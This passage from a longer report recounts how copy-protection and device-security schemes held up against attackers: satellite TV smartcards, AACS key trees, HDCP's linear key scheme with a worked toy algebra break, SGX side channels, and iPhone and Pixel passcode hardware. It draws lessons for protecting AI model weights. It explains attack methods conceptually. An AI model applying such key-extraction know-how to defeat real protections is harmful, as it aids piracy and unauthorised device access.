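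Kuhn also described sharing control words live, but only as a proposal that nobody had carried out. Permanent internet connections later made it practical. A server with one genuine card can supply many receivers, and the operator needs neither a laboratory nor any knowledge of the card's secrets. Tamper resistance does not prevent this, because the card works exactly as its maker intended. As cards became harder to clone, sharing became the easier way to steal the signal.

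New cards alone could not solve the problem in VideoCrypt, because the receiver contributed nothing unique to its exchange with the card. In a better design, the card encrypts each control word for one particular receiver, so no other receiver can use it. An attacker then has to break the receiver's chip or copy the picture after it is unscrambled. *The History of Satellite TV Piracy in the UK*, from the installer's blog Sat and PC Guy, says British piracy eventually moved to streaming whole channels over the internet, which requires only a working subscription and a way to copy the picture.

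An attacker can also recover control words from the scrambled signal. Neighbouring lines of a television picture are nearly identical, so a computer can try all 256 cut points for each line and keep the one that best matches the line above. Kuhn did this in 1995 on a university supercomputer, almost fast enough for live viewing, and by 2000 a PC could do it. The picture quality was poor, but no new card could have stopped the attack. BSkyB ended its VideoCrypt broadcasts on 1 October 2001. Digital television instead encrypts the whole video stream, with a cipher that leaked in 2002. In 2011 Tews, Wälde and Weiner found an attack on that cipher, but it needed eight terabytes of precomputed tables and was barely practical at the time.

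The later cards held up better, though how much better is uncertain. Kuhn wrote in 2000 that NDS probably made the most secure smartcard processors on the market, yet specialists had broken its two latest BSkyB cards and decided to keep quiet. By 2008, according to Zetter, satellite piracy in the United States was far below its peak. The chips had improved, but a European directive had also required member states to outlaw commercial card cloning by May 2000. Card sharing and streaming gave pirates less reason to attack the cards. So the lack of a public break in those years is weaker evidence about the cards' security than the breaks of the 1990s.

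### Why replacing the cards worked

Replacing the cards was expensive, but it could pay for itself. Anderson puts the cost at several dollars per subscriber, and the usual subscription at under $20 a month. At $20 a month, a 5% loss to piracy, like Sky's in 1995, comes to $12 a year per subscriber, so a $6 card would recover its cost by keeping pirates out for six months. Broadcasters were still reluctant to replace cards more than once a year, and pirates often needed only months to break the new ones.

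Better key management could have made renewal much cheaper. Kuhn proposed a pool of 300 keys arranged in ten rows of 30, with each card holding one key chosen at random from each row. The broadcaster uses these keys to send out new secrets. Suppose pirates open 20 cards. The chance that they have found any particular key is

1 − (29/30)²⁰ ≈ 0.49

Another customer's card becomes useless only if the pirates have found all ten of its keys, a chance of about 0.49¹⁰, or 0.08%. A broadcaster with five million subscribers would have to replace about 4,200 cards. Eurocrypt, another European system, arranged its keys in a tree so that it could shut out one card among ten million by sending the others a new master key in fewer than 50 messages. In both schemes the broadcaster first had to find out which keys the pirates had, so companies bought pirate cards and analysed them.

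Renewing the cards worked at all because the keys mainly protected programmes that had not yet been broadcast. When BSkyB switched to the series 10 card on 31 October 1995, the secrets of the 09 card lost almost all their value overnight. They could still unlock scrambled programmes that people had already recorded, but few viewers would pay much for last season's football. An AI model's weights, by contrast, are a single file that keeps its value after someone copies it. New chips could protect the developer's next model, but an owner-attacker who had extracted the old one would still have it.

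## What happened to the keys protecting Blu-ray discs and HDMI links?

Film studios had a harder version of the broadcasters' problem because they couldn't replace the discs they had already sold. A disc's encryption is fixed at the factory, and the film on it can keep selling for decades.

The DVD, which reached shops in late 1996, used the Content Scramble System (CSS). Its designers kept the cipher secret and gave it a 40-bit key, which allows only about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1999 a small group including the Norwegian teenager Jon Lech Johansen released DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs. CSS had no practical way to block a compromised player, and its cipher was so weak that programmers soon learned to calculate the keys they needed. The studios and electronics companies therefore wanted a successor that could still protect discs after some keys leaked.

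### A tree of keys

The successor was the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), introduced in 2005 for two rival formats, HD DVD and Blu-ray. It uses AES, a standard public cipher, with 128-bit keys. Schneier on Security's *More AACS Cracking* (2007) pointed out that the designers of both formats had expected attacks, and that the interesting question was how well the formats would recover.

Each Blu-ray player holds a set of secret device keys. Each disc carries a media key block, which contains many encrypted copies of a number called the media key. The player uses its device keys to compute a processing key, which decrypts one of the copies. The player then combines the media key with an identifier from the disc to unlock the title key, which decrypts the film. If someone steals a player's device keys, the licensing body can issue a new block for future discs that contains no copy those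 keys can decrypt.

AACS arranges the players in a tree so that the block needs far fewer copies than there are players. A separate copy for each of the roughly 2.1 billion players AACS allows for would take up 34 gigabytes at 16 bytes a copy, more than a single-layer Blu-ray disc holds.

Suppose there are eight players, arranged in a tree like a knockout tournament bracket. The licensing body picks a random number for the top of the tree. A one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, turns this number into two more, one for players 1–4 and one for players 5–8. The same function then produces a number for each pair, and finally one for each player. The number at player 3's place gives the processing key for "everyone except player 3".

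Player 3 must not obtain that number, so it receives only the numbers beside its own path down the tree, which are those for players 5–8, players 1–2 and player 4. From the number for players 5–8 it can work down to player 6's number and compute the key for "everyone except player 6". It can do the same for any player but itself.

To revoke player 3, the licensing body encrypts the media key on new discs with the key for "everyone except player 3", and the other seven players can still play them. To revoke player 6 as well, it includes two encrypted copies of the media key, one for players 1–4 except 3 and one for players 5–8 except 6. Each half of the tree therefore has its own set of random numbers, and so does each pair. Player 3 stores three numbers for the whole tree, two for its half and one for its pair, six in all. Each further revocation adds at most two copies to the block, however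 many players there are.

A reader's comment under *AACS*, a post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives the tree's real dimensions. The full tree has 31 levels, but AACS divides it into 512 smaller trees of 22 levels. Each player stores 22 × 23 / 2 = 253 device keys. Every small tree has one place that no player occupies, so before any revocations a disc needs 512 copies of the media key, each for all the players in one small tree except the empty place.

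### One key for every disc

The first HD DVDs went on sale in the United States on 18 April 2006. That December, a programmer calling himself muslix64 released BackupHDDVD, which could decrypt a disc if the user supplied its title key. People found title keys by searching a PC's memory while a software player was running. This was cumbersome because someone with the necessary skill had to obtain each film and publish its key.

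In February 2007 a member of the Doom9 internet forum called arnezami extracted a processing key from a software player. According to Princeton CITP, the key could apparently decrypt every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc on the market. All the discs so far had used the same 512 processing keys, including the one arnezami found. Each player can compute billions of processing keys, and arnezami's would have been much less useful if the licensing body had used a different selection on each disc.

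Varying the keys would also have helped trace the leak. One processing key out of 512 narrowed the source to about 0.2% of all possible players, and several keys would have narrowed it further. AACS had a second tracing feature, called sequence keys, which Princeton CITP had not seen on any disc. A commenter objected that processing keys were never meant for tracing. Even if that is so, repeating the same key was still a mistake, because it let one stolen number open every disc.

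The licensing body sent takedown notices to websites that published the key. The notices drew more attention to the key, and the news site Digg stopped deleting it after its users revolted.

### Renewal that arrived too late

In April 2007 AACS LA, the licensing body, announced that it was expiring the keys of the affected software players. Customers could download new software with new keys. The first discs that the old keys could not unlock, including the *Matrix* trilogy, were due on 22 May. Engadget's *Newest AACS circumvented* (2007) reported on 17 May that SlySoft, a company in Antigua, had already updated its copying program to handle them.

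Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) explains that SlySoft had apparently taken a key from another player and kept it in reserve until the licensing body revoked the others. The licensing body could identify the player by pressing test discs. A commenter suggested making a disc that only half of all players could open, trying it in SlySoft's program, and then halving the remaining group. Repeating this with 31 discs would identify one player among 2.1 billion. But the licence agreement gave manufacturers 90 days' notice before a revocation, and until then every new disc could be copied.

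The table shows how long each block lasted, where both dates are known at least roughly.

| Block | First discs | Known break | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 April 2006 | 13 February 2007 | 10 months |
| 3 | 22 May 2007 | 17 May 2007 | 5 days before release |
| 4 | Autumn 2007 | 30 October 2007 | Weeks at most |
| 7 | 6 April 2008 | 11 April 2008 | 5 days |
| 8 | 26 August 2008 | 26 August 2008 | Same day |
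| 9 | About 3 September 2008 | 20 March 2009 | 6½ months |
| 12 | 9 October 2008 | 6 April 2009 | 6 months |

The last two intervals look like a recovery, but they probably aren't. The dates for blocks 3, 7 and 8 are those on which SlySoft's commercial program could copy the discs. For blocks 9 and 12 they are the dates on which hobbyists announced their results on Doom9, and SlySoft had no reason to tell anyone how it opened a disc. (The licensing body skipped blocks 2, 5 and 6.)

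Even without reserve keys, the attackers had the advantage. Suppose a revocation takes 90 days and attackers then need 21 days to find a new key. Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) gives 21 days as a guess for the updated software. In each 111-day round, new discs are safe from copying for 21 days, or 19% of the time. Even those discs can be copied later, because the next player's keys open every disc that player can play. The tree worked as designed, shutting out one player without harming the rest, but it could only delay copying, usually too briefly to be of much use.

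### Why software players were the weak point

A software player has to put its keys in the PC's memory, which the owner can read. The player's programmers can scatter and disguise the keys, but the owner can stop the program at any point with a debugger, or run it in a virtual machine and inspect everything. Princeton CITP judged that analysts always beat such disguises if they are willing to work hard. New keys are quick to issue, but the programmers also had to restructure the software so that attackers couldn't repeat the old analysis. That took months, and studios reportedly postponed films while they waited.

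All copies of a software player apparently shared the same keys, so one theft forced every customer to update. The tree had room to give each living-room player its own keys, which were harder to extract from a chip than from software. But unique keys don't protect against a class break, because an attacker whose player is revoked can use the same attack on another of the same model. Revoking the whole model would leave honest customers with players that couldn't show new films.

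One commenter suspected that the licensing body knew all this and allowed software players anyway because standalone players were late and expensive. That seems plausible, since a new format needs an audience. But hackers did not depend on PC software alone. *Full AACSess*, the abstract of a later CCC conference talk, reports that they also took new keys from software updates and the PlayStation 3's firmware. Others altered the firmware of Microsoft's HD DVD drive for the Xbox 360 so that it gave out the disc identifier without authenticating the requester.

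### Playback inside an enclave

For Ultra HD Blu-ray, which arrived in 2015 and 2016, the licensing body tried to remove the weak point. It kept the specification of the new scheme, AACS 2, confidential and limited PC playback to one program, PowerDVD, on Intel processors with Software Guard Extensions (SGX). SGX is a trusted execution environment. Even the operating system can't read its protected memory, called an enclave, so the debugging methods of 2007 no longer worked. The processor can also attest to what the enclave is running.

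TweakTown's *AACS 4K Blu-ray copy protection scheme allegedly cracked* reported the first apparently exact copy of an Ultra HD disc, *The Smurfs 2*, after the format had been on sale for about a year. A copying tool called DeUHD followed in autumn 2017, and then someone leaked dozens of AACS 2 keys. TorrentFreak's *AnyDVD Supports UHD Blu-Ray Ripping, While Devices Patch Security Holes* says many discs could now be copied, although nobody had confirmed a break of AACS 2 itself. Drive makers responded with firmware that blocked the copying tools, and LG advertised its version as improving compatibility.

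Two films released in May 2018 used a revised scheme, AACS 2.1, which added information for tracing the player that had decrypted a copy. DeUHD could copy them about a month later, according to TorrentFreak's *DeUHD Beats ‘New’ AACS 2.1 UHD Blu-ray Disc Protection*. DeUHD's developers told TorrentFreak that this was not too difficult and just took some time.

None of these reports explains where the keys came from. Adam Batori gave the first public account of an attack on the enclave in a 2023 talk, *Full AACSess*. He used side channels in Intel's hardware to extract AACS 2 keys from the enclave and get past the obfuscation in PowerDVD's code. He also described for the first time how AACS 2 derives its keys, and played an Ultra HD disc on an unapproved system.

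Intel had released fixes for known SGX flaws, but many PCs receive them as motherboard firmware updates, which an owner trying to extract the keys can decline to install. Batori examined updates from six motherboard makers and concluded that breaking SGX was easy and cheap. Attestation lets a company refuse to send keys to an unpatched PC, but refusing also locks out honest customers whose motherboard maker has been slow to release the update. If the company trusts unpatched PCs instead, attackers will use them.

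The enclave therefore went about eight years without a public break, although the films it protected were being copied after little more than a year. Pirates may have broken SGX in 2017 and kept quiet, or taken the keys from something else, such as a standalone player. If they used another device, the enclave held up for years but protected very little, because weaker devices could play every film too. By the time of Batori's talk, Intel had dropped SGX from its newer PC processors, so these can't officially play Ultra HD discs, as gHacks' *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs* (2022) reported. Intel kept SGX in its server chips, which have since faced physical attacks.

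### HDCP: a secret in every television

A player that decrypts a film still has to send it to a screen. High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), which Intel developed and began licensing through a subsidiary in 2000, encrypts the video on the cable, usually an HDMI cable. Any player has to work with any television, even if the two have never been connected before and neither has internet access.

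HDCP's designers solved this with a secret table of numbers, the master matrix M, which only the licensing body holds. Each device gets a public list of numbers, v, and a private list, u, which the licensing body computes from M:

u = M·v

When two devices connect, they exchange their public lists. Each multiplies the other's public list by its own private list, entry by entry, and adds up the results. Both get the same total, which they use as a shared key.

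A toy version has lists of two numbers and keeps only remainders after division by 11. Let the first row of M be 3, 5 and the second row 5, 2. If the player's public list is (1, 2), its private list is

(3×1 + 5×2, 5×1 + 2×2) = (13, 9) → (2, 9)

If the television's public list is (3, 1), its private list is

(3×3 + 5×1, 5×3 + 2×1) = (14, 17) → (3, 6)

The player computes 2×3 + 9×1 = 15, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 11. The television computes 3×1 + 6×2 = 15, which also leaves 4. Someone who taps the cable sees only the public lists and can't calculate the 4.

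Now suppose an attacker extracts both private lists. The attacker doesn't know the first row of M, so calls it a, b. The two devices give two equations:

a + 2b = 2
3a + b = 3

Doubling the second equation and subtracting the first gives 5a = 4. Since 5 × 3 = 15 leaves a remainder of 4, a is 3. Then 2b = 2 − 3 = −1, which is the same as 10, so b is 5. The second row, c, d, works the same way:

c + 2d = 9
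3c + d = 6

This gives 5c = 3, so c is 5 and d is 2. The attacker now knows all of M and can forge keys for devices that never existed. For the public list (2, 3), the private list is (21, 16), which reduces to (10, 5). When the forged device connects to the player, the player computes 2×2 + 9×3 = 31 and the forged device computes 10×1 + 5×2 = 20. Both leave a remainder of 9, so the player accepts the forged device.

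In the real scheme each list has 40 numbers, so M has 40 × 40 = 1,600 entries. One device's private list gives 40 equations, so 40 devices give all 1,600. The devices must be independent, meaning that no public list is a combination of the others. Otherwise some of the equations would be redundant.

### A warning nine years early

Several researchers spotted the problem in 2001. One of them, Niels Ferguson, withheld his results because he feared an American law against circumventing copy protection. Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues published theirs that November in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System*. They proved that every scheme with HDCP's interface must have this flaw, no matter how the licensing body chose its secret. Revocation would be useless, because an attacker with M can make new keys that are on no blacklist.

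Crosby and colleagues also pointed out that an attacker could easily get 40 keys. Manufacturers could buy 10,000 key pairs for $16,000, or $64 for 40 at that rate. The licensing body was in effect selling each customer a large part of its master secret.

HDCP's designers told Crosby and colleagues that they had wanted a circuit with fewer than 10,000 gates, which ruled out the usual public-key methods. Crosby's team thought a secure design might fit in under 30,000. As with the first Xbox's 512-byte boot ROM, a small saving on each device led to a design that the maker couldn't repair later.

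In April 2006 Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten explained the attack with a four-device example in Princeton CITP's *Making and Breaking HDCP Handshakes* and said a break was only a matter of time. A reader soon posted a program that did the algebra. The only remaining step was to extract the keys from enough devices.

### How the finders did it

In September 2010, someone anonymously posted the master matrix on Pastebin, a site for sharing text. Intel confirmed within days that it was genuine, according to Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*. Outsiders did not know whether an insider had leaked it or someone had calculated it. In December 2024, segher and Wanda revealed in *The Master Key* that they had calculated it with a hacker called bushing. Segher, a member of fail0verflow, had also found the repeated random number that exposed Sony's PlayStation 3 signing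 keys, according to CCC's *The master key* (2024).

The group found seven to nine key pairs in manufacturers' published firmware updates. It considered buying Mac laptops to get the rest, but their keys were hard to extract. It then turned to cheap Nvidia graphics cards, which stored their HDCP keys encrypted. A secure coprocessor inside the graphics chip decrypted them with built-in secrets that ordinary programs could not read.

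But ordinary programs could combine those secrets with other data, and the coprocessor would accept the result as a program's signature. The group took a valid signature and mixed in a single bit of a secret. The program ran only if the bit was 0, because a 1 changed the signature and made it invalid. Repeating this for each bit revealed a 128-bit secret in 128 tries instead of up to 2¹²⁸, much as the timing attack on the Xbox 360 had revealed a hash byte by byte.

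The secrets were the same in every chip of this design, so the group could now get the HDCP key from any such card. Bushing bought about 45 cards from an online shop and later returned them. The price had risen by then, and the shop refunded the higher price, so the group made a profit. Nvidia had already fixed the flaw in its next generation of chips before the group looked at any of them, but the old cards were still on sale and their keys still worked.

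Buying extra cards was sensible because, in simulations by Crosby and colleagues, 40 random devices were independent only 29.5% of the time, while a set of 50 contained 40 independent ones 99.9% of the time. The real equations don't determine M uniquely, because every public list has exactly 20 ones and 20 zeros, but any solution works equally well. Segher filled the undetermined part with random numbers so that nobody could work out which devices the keys came from. The group offered the matrix to WikiLeaks and, when WikiLeaks declined, posted it on Pastebin.

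HDCP 1 thus went ten years without a public break, even though a method for breaking it was publicly available for nearly nine of them. One reason may be that few pirates needed to break it, because copying programs had been able to decrypt discs since 2007. The compressed film on a disc also takes up at most 50 gigabytes, whereas two hours of uncompressed high-definition video at 24 frames a second take up about 1.1 terabytes.

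### What the leak changed

Felten expected the leak to change little for consumers. In Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* he called HDCP "less a security system than a tool for shaping the consumer electronics market". Even after the leak, a company that wants to sell a television has to take a licence, pay for keys and follow the licence's rules. Intel also expected little to change, and threatened legal action against anyone who sold unlicensed devices. They were largely right, as HDCP still had over 550 licensees at the end of 2015, according to Digital Content Protection and Warner Bros.'s *Complaint for Damages and Injunctive Relief* (2015).

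HDCP 2, which was reaching products by 2012, replaces the linear scheme with standard cryptography. The licensing body signs a certificate for each receiver, and the signing key never goes into a device. An attacker who steals the keys of 40 televisions can impersonate those 40 until the licensing body revokes them, but learns nothing about any other device's keys.

The new protocol also had mistakes. Cryptography Engineering's *Reposted* (2012), a post by the cryptographer Matthew Green, describes one in version 2.1. Some receivers had nowhere safe to store the secret they shared with a player, so they encrypted it by XORing it with a keystream and gave the result to the player to keep. The player chose the number that determined the keystream. An attacker who had recorded a connection could pose as the player, repeat its number and submit the encrypted secret as if it were a new one. The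 receiver then applied the same keystream again, which decrypted the secret, and sent it back. Another researcher confirmed the flaw on a Samsung television and a phone. The licensing body corrected it in version 2.2.

In November 2015 pirated copies of 4K programmes from Netflix and Amazon began to appear. The following month HDCP's licensing body and Warner Bros. sued LegendSky, a Chinese company whose HDFury devices let HDCP 2.2 video play on screens that didn't support HDCP 2.2. Nobody has shown that pirates used these devices. Engadget's *4K copy protection removal shop settles for $5.2 million* (2016) reports LegendSky's defence that the devices only weakened HDCP and did not remove it. That defence may have been legally sound, but if a device passes the video on under HDCP 1, anyone with the master key matrix leaked in 2010 can decrypt it. LegendSky later settled on confidential terms,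 while another seller, Ace Deal, agreed to pay $5.2 million.

No one appears to have published a way to forge HDCP 2 keys in bulk. The licensing body was still revising its licence in March 2024, and W3C's *Encrypted Media Extensions HDCP Version Registry* (2025) lists the versions of HDCP that websites can request before sending a film.

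## How well have smartphone security chips held?

Unlike the disc players and televisions, which held every secret an attacker needed, a phone that is switched off does not contain its passcode, which only its user knows. Whoever steals or seizes the phone has to guess the passcode as well as defeat the hardware. The attacker is usually a thief or a police force, because the person who bought the phone wants it to stay locked.

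### Why guesses have to run on the phone

Every iPhone since the 5s of 2013 has a Secure Enclave. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* describes it as a separate processor within the main chip, with its own boot ROM, protected memory and small operating system, sepOS. Each chip also has a random key, the UID, burned into its fuses during manufacture. Software can use the enclave to encrypt or decrypt data with the UID, but no software, including sepOS, can read the key itself. Since the A9 chip of 2015, the enclave has generated the UID itself, so neither Apple nor its suppliers have a copy.

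The enclave mixes the passcode with the UID to produce the keys that unlock the user's files. If an attacker copies the encrypted files to a faster computer, guessing passcodes there is useless without the UID. Every guess has to go through that one phone's chip. According to Apple's *Passcodes and passwords*, the chip repeats the calculation often enough to make each guess take about 80 milliseconds. Trying all six-digit codes therefore takes

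1,000,000 × 0.08 seconds = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

The table compares this with guessing by an attacker who has somehow extracted the UID and can use other computers. The last column assumes a million guesses a second.

| Passcode | Possible codes | All guesses on the phone | All guesses elsewhere, with the UID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four digits | 10,000 | 13 minutes | 0.01 seconds |
| Six digits | 1 million | 22 hours | 1 second |
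| Six lowercase letters and digits | 2.2 billion | 5.5 years | 36 minutes |
| Ten lowercase letters and digits | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 9.3 million years | 116 years |

On average, an attacker finds the code after trying half the possible combinations. A long random passphrase would take too long to guess either way, but few people want to type one dozens of times a day.

Since 22 hours is not much protection, the enclave also imposes delays between guesses, rising from one minute after the fourth wrong code to eight hours after the ninth, for a total of 12 hours and 21 minutes. The tenth wrong code disables the phone, or erases it if the user has chosen that setting. Ten guesses at a random six-digit code have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, though many people choose codes that are easier to guess.

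The limit on passcode guesses depends on the reliability of the memory that holds the count. In iPhones released since autumn 2020, a second chip with its own tamper detection keeps the count and communicates with the enclave over an encrypted link. It adds one to the counter before it checks the passcode, so an attacker can't keep a wrong guess from being counted by cutting the power afterward. If the count exceeds the limit, the chip erases a random value that the phone needs to unlock the files, so even the right passcode no longer unlocks them.

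Google's Pixel phones have had a comparable chip since the Pixel 3 in 2018, first the Titan M and, from the Pixel 6, the Titan M2. Most cheaper Android phones check the passcode in a trusted execution environment on the main processor. An attacker who breaks into that environment can get the keys, whereas on a Pixel the attacker has to break the separate chip too. *Demystifying phone unlocking tools* (2026), by the Italian digital rights group Osservatorio Nessuno, calls a separate chip the most important factor in whether a switched-off phone resists unlocking.

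### The San Bernardino iPhone

In December 2015, after a terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California, the FBI recovered an iPhone 5c, a model that had gone on sale in September 2013. The phone had a UID but no enclave, so the ordinary operating system limited passcode guesses and kept the count in the phone's flash memory.

*The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring* (Skorobogatov, 2016) recounts the dispute that followed. Neither the FBI nor the National Security Agency could unlock the phone, so the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write a version of the operating system without the limits. Apple refused, though it could presumably have done so, because the phone runs any software Apple signs. In March 2016 the Justice Department dropped the case, saying it had got into the phone by other means. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that an Australian company, Azimuth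 Security, had unlocked the phone for $900,000.

Several experts had suggested a cheaper method called NAND mirroring, after the type of flash memory in the phone. The attacker copies the memory, tries a few codes, and then restores the copy, along with the old count of wrong guesses. The FBI's director, James Comey, told reporters that it didn't work. In September 2016 Skorobogatov showed that it did, using cheap parts from ordinary electronics distributors and phones bought on eBay. The difficult steps were removing a glued-down memory chip without damaging it and working out an undocumented protocol. In an early attempt, the power lines could not supply the memory's peak current, which corrupted its contents. Later, longer wires distorted the signals and crashed the phone.

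The iPhone 5c allowed six guesses before the wait reached a minute, so trying all 10,000 four-digit codes takes 1,667 rounds of restoring the flash memory, restarting the phone and guessing. If each round takes 90 seconds, that is 42 hours. A six-digit code would need up to 166,667 rounds, or 174 days. Flash memory survives only tens of thousands of rewrites, so the attacker would probably also wear out several chips.

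Skorobogatov never extracted the UID. The phone's processor still did every calculation, and he removed only the limit on how often it did them. From the iPhone 5s onwards, Apple kept the Secure Enclave's data in separate memory that only the enclave could reach, which blocked this version of the attack. That memory had no security features of its own until the A12 chip in 2018.

### checkm8 and the chips it did not reach

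On 27 September 2019 a hacker called axi0mX released checkm8, which exploits a flaw in the boot ROM of Apple's chips from the A5 to the A11. Like the Switch's flaw, it was in the code that handles USB messages in a recovery mode. It affected every iPhone from the 4S (October 2011) to the iPhone X (November 2017), so the first public break came nearly eight years after release for the oldest model and less than two years after release for the newest. Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019) notes that the previous public boot ROM exploit for iPhones dated from 2010. George Hotz wrote that exploit and attacked the PlayStation 3's hypervisor in the same year.

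Checkm8 let anyone holding an affected phone run their own code on its main processor until the next restart, and Apple could not fix phones it had already sold. But CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, pointed out that attackers still needed the passcode or fingerprint to reach data protected by the Secure Enclave. The enclave starts from its own boot ROM and keeps counting wrong guesses even if an attacker controls the main processor. On the A10 and A11, it also withholds passcode-protected data when the phone starts in the recovery mode that checkm8 uses.

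The exploit was much more serious for the 5c, where it could bypass the limits on passcode guesses without soldering. An attacker could then try all six-digit codes in about 22 hours instead of 174 days. Trail of Bits advised owners of every iPhone to use a passcode with letters as well as digits. That was sound advice even for phones with an enclave, since only the passcode's length protects the phone if someone bypasses the limit.

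Attackers did find flaws in the enclave itself. In 2020 the Chinese group Pangu announced one in the enclave's boot ROM on chips up to the A11. That October, MacRumors' *Apple's T2 Chip Has Unpatchable Security Flaw, Claims Researcher* (2020) reported a related claim about the T2, which contains the enclave in Apple's last Intel-based Macs. The attack needed a malicious cable or other attached device and did not survive a restart. Apple says the main processor sends sepOS to the enclave at every start, so MacRumors seems to be mistaken that the flaw can't be fixed because sepOS is in read-only memory. The permanent flaw is more likely in the boot ROM that receives sepOS.

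Apple had already planned for such a flaw. Since the A13 chip of 2019, a separate circuit has recorded a hash of the software the enclave starts, and this hash is used to calculate some keys. Altered software therefore gets different keys, even if a bug in the boot ROM lets it run. This should also make it harder for Apple to obey an order like the one in the San Bernardino case, because a newly signed sepOS would have a different hash too.

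Google's Titan M also had a software flaw. In August 2022, almost four years after the Pixel 3 went on sale, researchers from the French company Quarkslab showed that one command could write a single byte outside its proper place in the chip's memory. They used this to take full control of the chip's software and read keys that the chip was supposed to keep from the phone. To send the command, an attacker first had to take over the main processor or reach the wires between the two chips. Google had fixed the flaw in an update that June, which it could do because the bug was not in the chip's boot ROM.

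### What the unlocking companies can open

Companies that sell unlocking tools to police forces are the best-funded phone attackers whose results are partly public. The leading ones are Cellebrite, an Israeli company, and the maker of GrayKey, now part of Magnet Forensics. In 2018 GrayKey cost $15,000 for 300 phones, or $50 each, and $30,000 for unlimited use. It reportedly found four-digit codes in about two hours and six-digit codes in three days or more, so it had a way past the enclave's delays. Osservatorio Nessuno describes these companies' methods as ordinary. The companies' contribution is to find an exploit for each combination of hardware and software and package it for officers with little training.

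The protection a smartphone's security chip provides depends heavily on whether the user has entered the passcode since the phone last started. Before the first unlock, the keys to most of the user's files don't exist anywhere in the phone, and the attacker has to guess the passcode. After the first unlock, the phone keeps many of those keys ready so it can receive messages while its screen is locked. The attacker can then skip the passcode and look for a bug in the running software. A server running an AI model is always in this second state, because it has to decrypt the weights to use them.

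According to Cellebrite's support tables for April 2024, which leaked that July, the company could guess passcodes on the iPhone XR and 11 running iOS versions from late 2023 and early 2024. It listed support for the iPhone 12 and later on those versions as "coming soon", and it was still researching all iPhones with the newest software. It could not guess passcodes on a Pixel 6, 7 or 8 that had been turned off, although it could take data from many of these phones if they had been unlocked since being turned on.

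The limits of the tools closely match the changes in hardware. The iPhone 12 was the first iPhone with the chip that counts guesses and erases its own secrets, and the Pixel 6 was the first phone with the Titan M2. Users of both companies' tools have said the tools can't guess passcodes on the iPhone 12, the Pixel 6 or anything newer. This is better evidence than a lack of published attacks, because the companies had customers waiting and therefore a strong reason to try. But it only shows what the companies offered at one time, and they may not list everything they can do.

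A later leak fits the same pattern. 404 Media's *Someone Snuck Into a Cellebrite Microsoft Teams Call* describes a slide about Pixel phones that an uninvited participant captured in 2025. Cellebrite could reportedly extract data from locked Pixels running Google's software, up to the Pixel 9, but could not guess their passcodes. Pixels with recent versions of GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, reportedly resisted extraction even if they had been unlocked since they were last turned on. The hardware was the same, so the difference must have come from the software.

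Apple responded by shortening the time a seized phone stays in the weaker state. Since late 2024, iPhones have restarted automatically after about three days without an unlock. The unlocking companies then looked for ways to stop the restart. TechSpot's *New GrayKey feature lets police stop seized iPhones from becoming harder* (2026) describes a device, GrayKey Preserve, and a matching mode for existing GrayKey systems, both meant to hold an iPhone in the state it was in when police took it. *Police may have new ways to access data on locked iPhones* (Washenko, 2026) attributes the news to a training video. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Police forensic tools may bypass key phone security feature* presents the workaround as a claim by GrayKey's maker.

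If the device works, Apple's software updates do less to protect seized phones. Police can keep a seized phone offline so that it doesn't receive updates. If they can also hold it in the weaker state for a year, they can use any flaw found during that year, including ones Apple has already fixed for everyone else.

*Possible new Cellebrite iPhone Radio Zero-Day* (Schneier, 2026) relays a blogger's account of a confidential Cellebrite document about a new product called Advanced Unlocks. The product reportedly uses a dedicated appliance with a range of about 8 metres to get into an iPhone after the first unlock, even when the phone restricts its USB port. The range suggests a flaw in the phone's radio software, and the method does not involve guessing the passcode or attacking the enclave. One reader replied that Apple had already patched the flaw, and another quoted a passage about a repaired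 bug in code that handles Bluetooth connections.

These tools also spread beyond the customers their makers choose. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found forensic traces of Cellebrite's software on the iPhone of the Russian opposition politician Andrey Pivovarov. *Russia cracked an activist’s iPhone with Cellebrite* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia used the software months after the company said it had cut ties with the country.

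### Has anyone extracted the fused key?

All these attacks recovered data without reading the UID, either by removing the limit on guessing or by taking keys from a phone that was already using them. No one appears to have published a way to read the UID from an iPhone with a Secure Enclave. In 2021, German researchers recovered the fused key of an iPhone 4, a 2010 model with no enclave, by measuring a side channel while the chip encrypted data. They could then guess its passcode on other computers, as in the last column of the table above.

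Apple has protected its enclaves against detailed power analysis since the A9. They run at a low clock speed and contain circuits that monitor voltage and frequency. If these circuits detect a glitch, the enclave's clocks stop until the chip resets. The enclave also authenticates what it stores in the phone's main memory, and since the A11 it detects old data that an attacker has copied back. The Xbox 360 lacked both of these memory protections for some of its memory, which Bad Update exploited.

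Those defences are known from Apple's description of its own product, and it is hard to say how far they explain the lack of reported UID extractions. Police want messages and photographs, and exploiting a software bug is a cheaper way to get them than a laboratory attack that destroys phones while the attackers practise. Extracting one phone's UID would also open only that phone. Intelligence agencies may have extracted UIDs without telling anyone.

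### EUCLEAK and the value of a certificate

Side-channel attacks have defeated other modern security chips. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024), published on 3 September 2024, describes an attack on secure elements from Infineon, one of the largest makers of such chips. Roche demonstrated it on the YubiKey 5, a small device that people plug into a computer to prove their identity when logging in. He did not test any phones, and Apple's enclave is not an Infineon chip. The result is still useful here because the targets had passed far more outside scrutiny than most phone hardware.

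The YubiKey signs messages with ECDSA, the scheme that Sony misused on the PlayStation 3. A signature involves dividing by a fresh random number k, and anyone who learns k can calculate the private key. Infineon's software prepared for this division with Euclid's algorithm, which divides one number by another, then divides the second number by the remainder, and continues until nothing is left. In the small PlayStation example, n was 19 and k was 5:

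19 = 3 × 5 + 4
5 = 1 × 4 + 1
4 = 4 × 1 + 0

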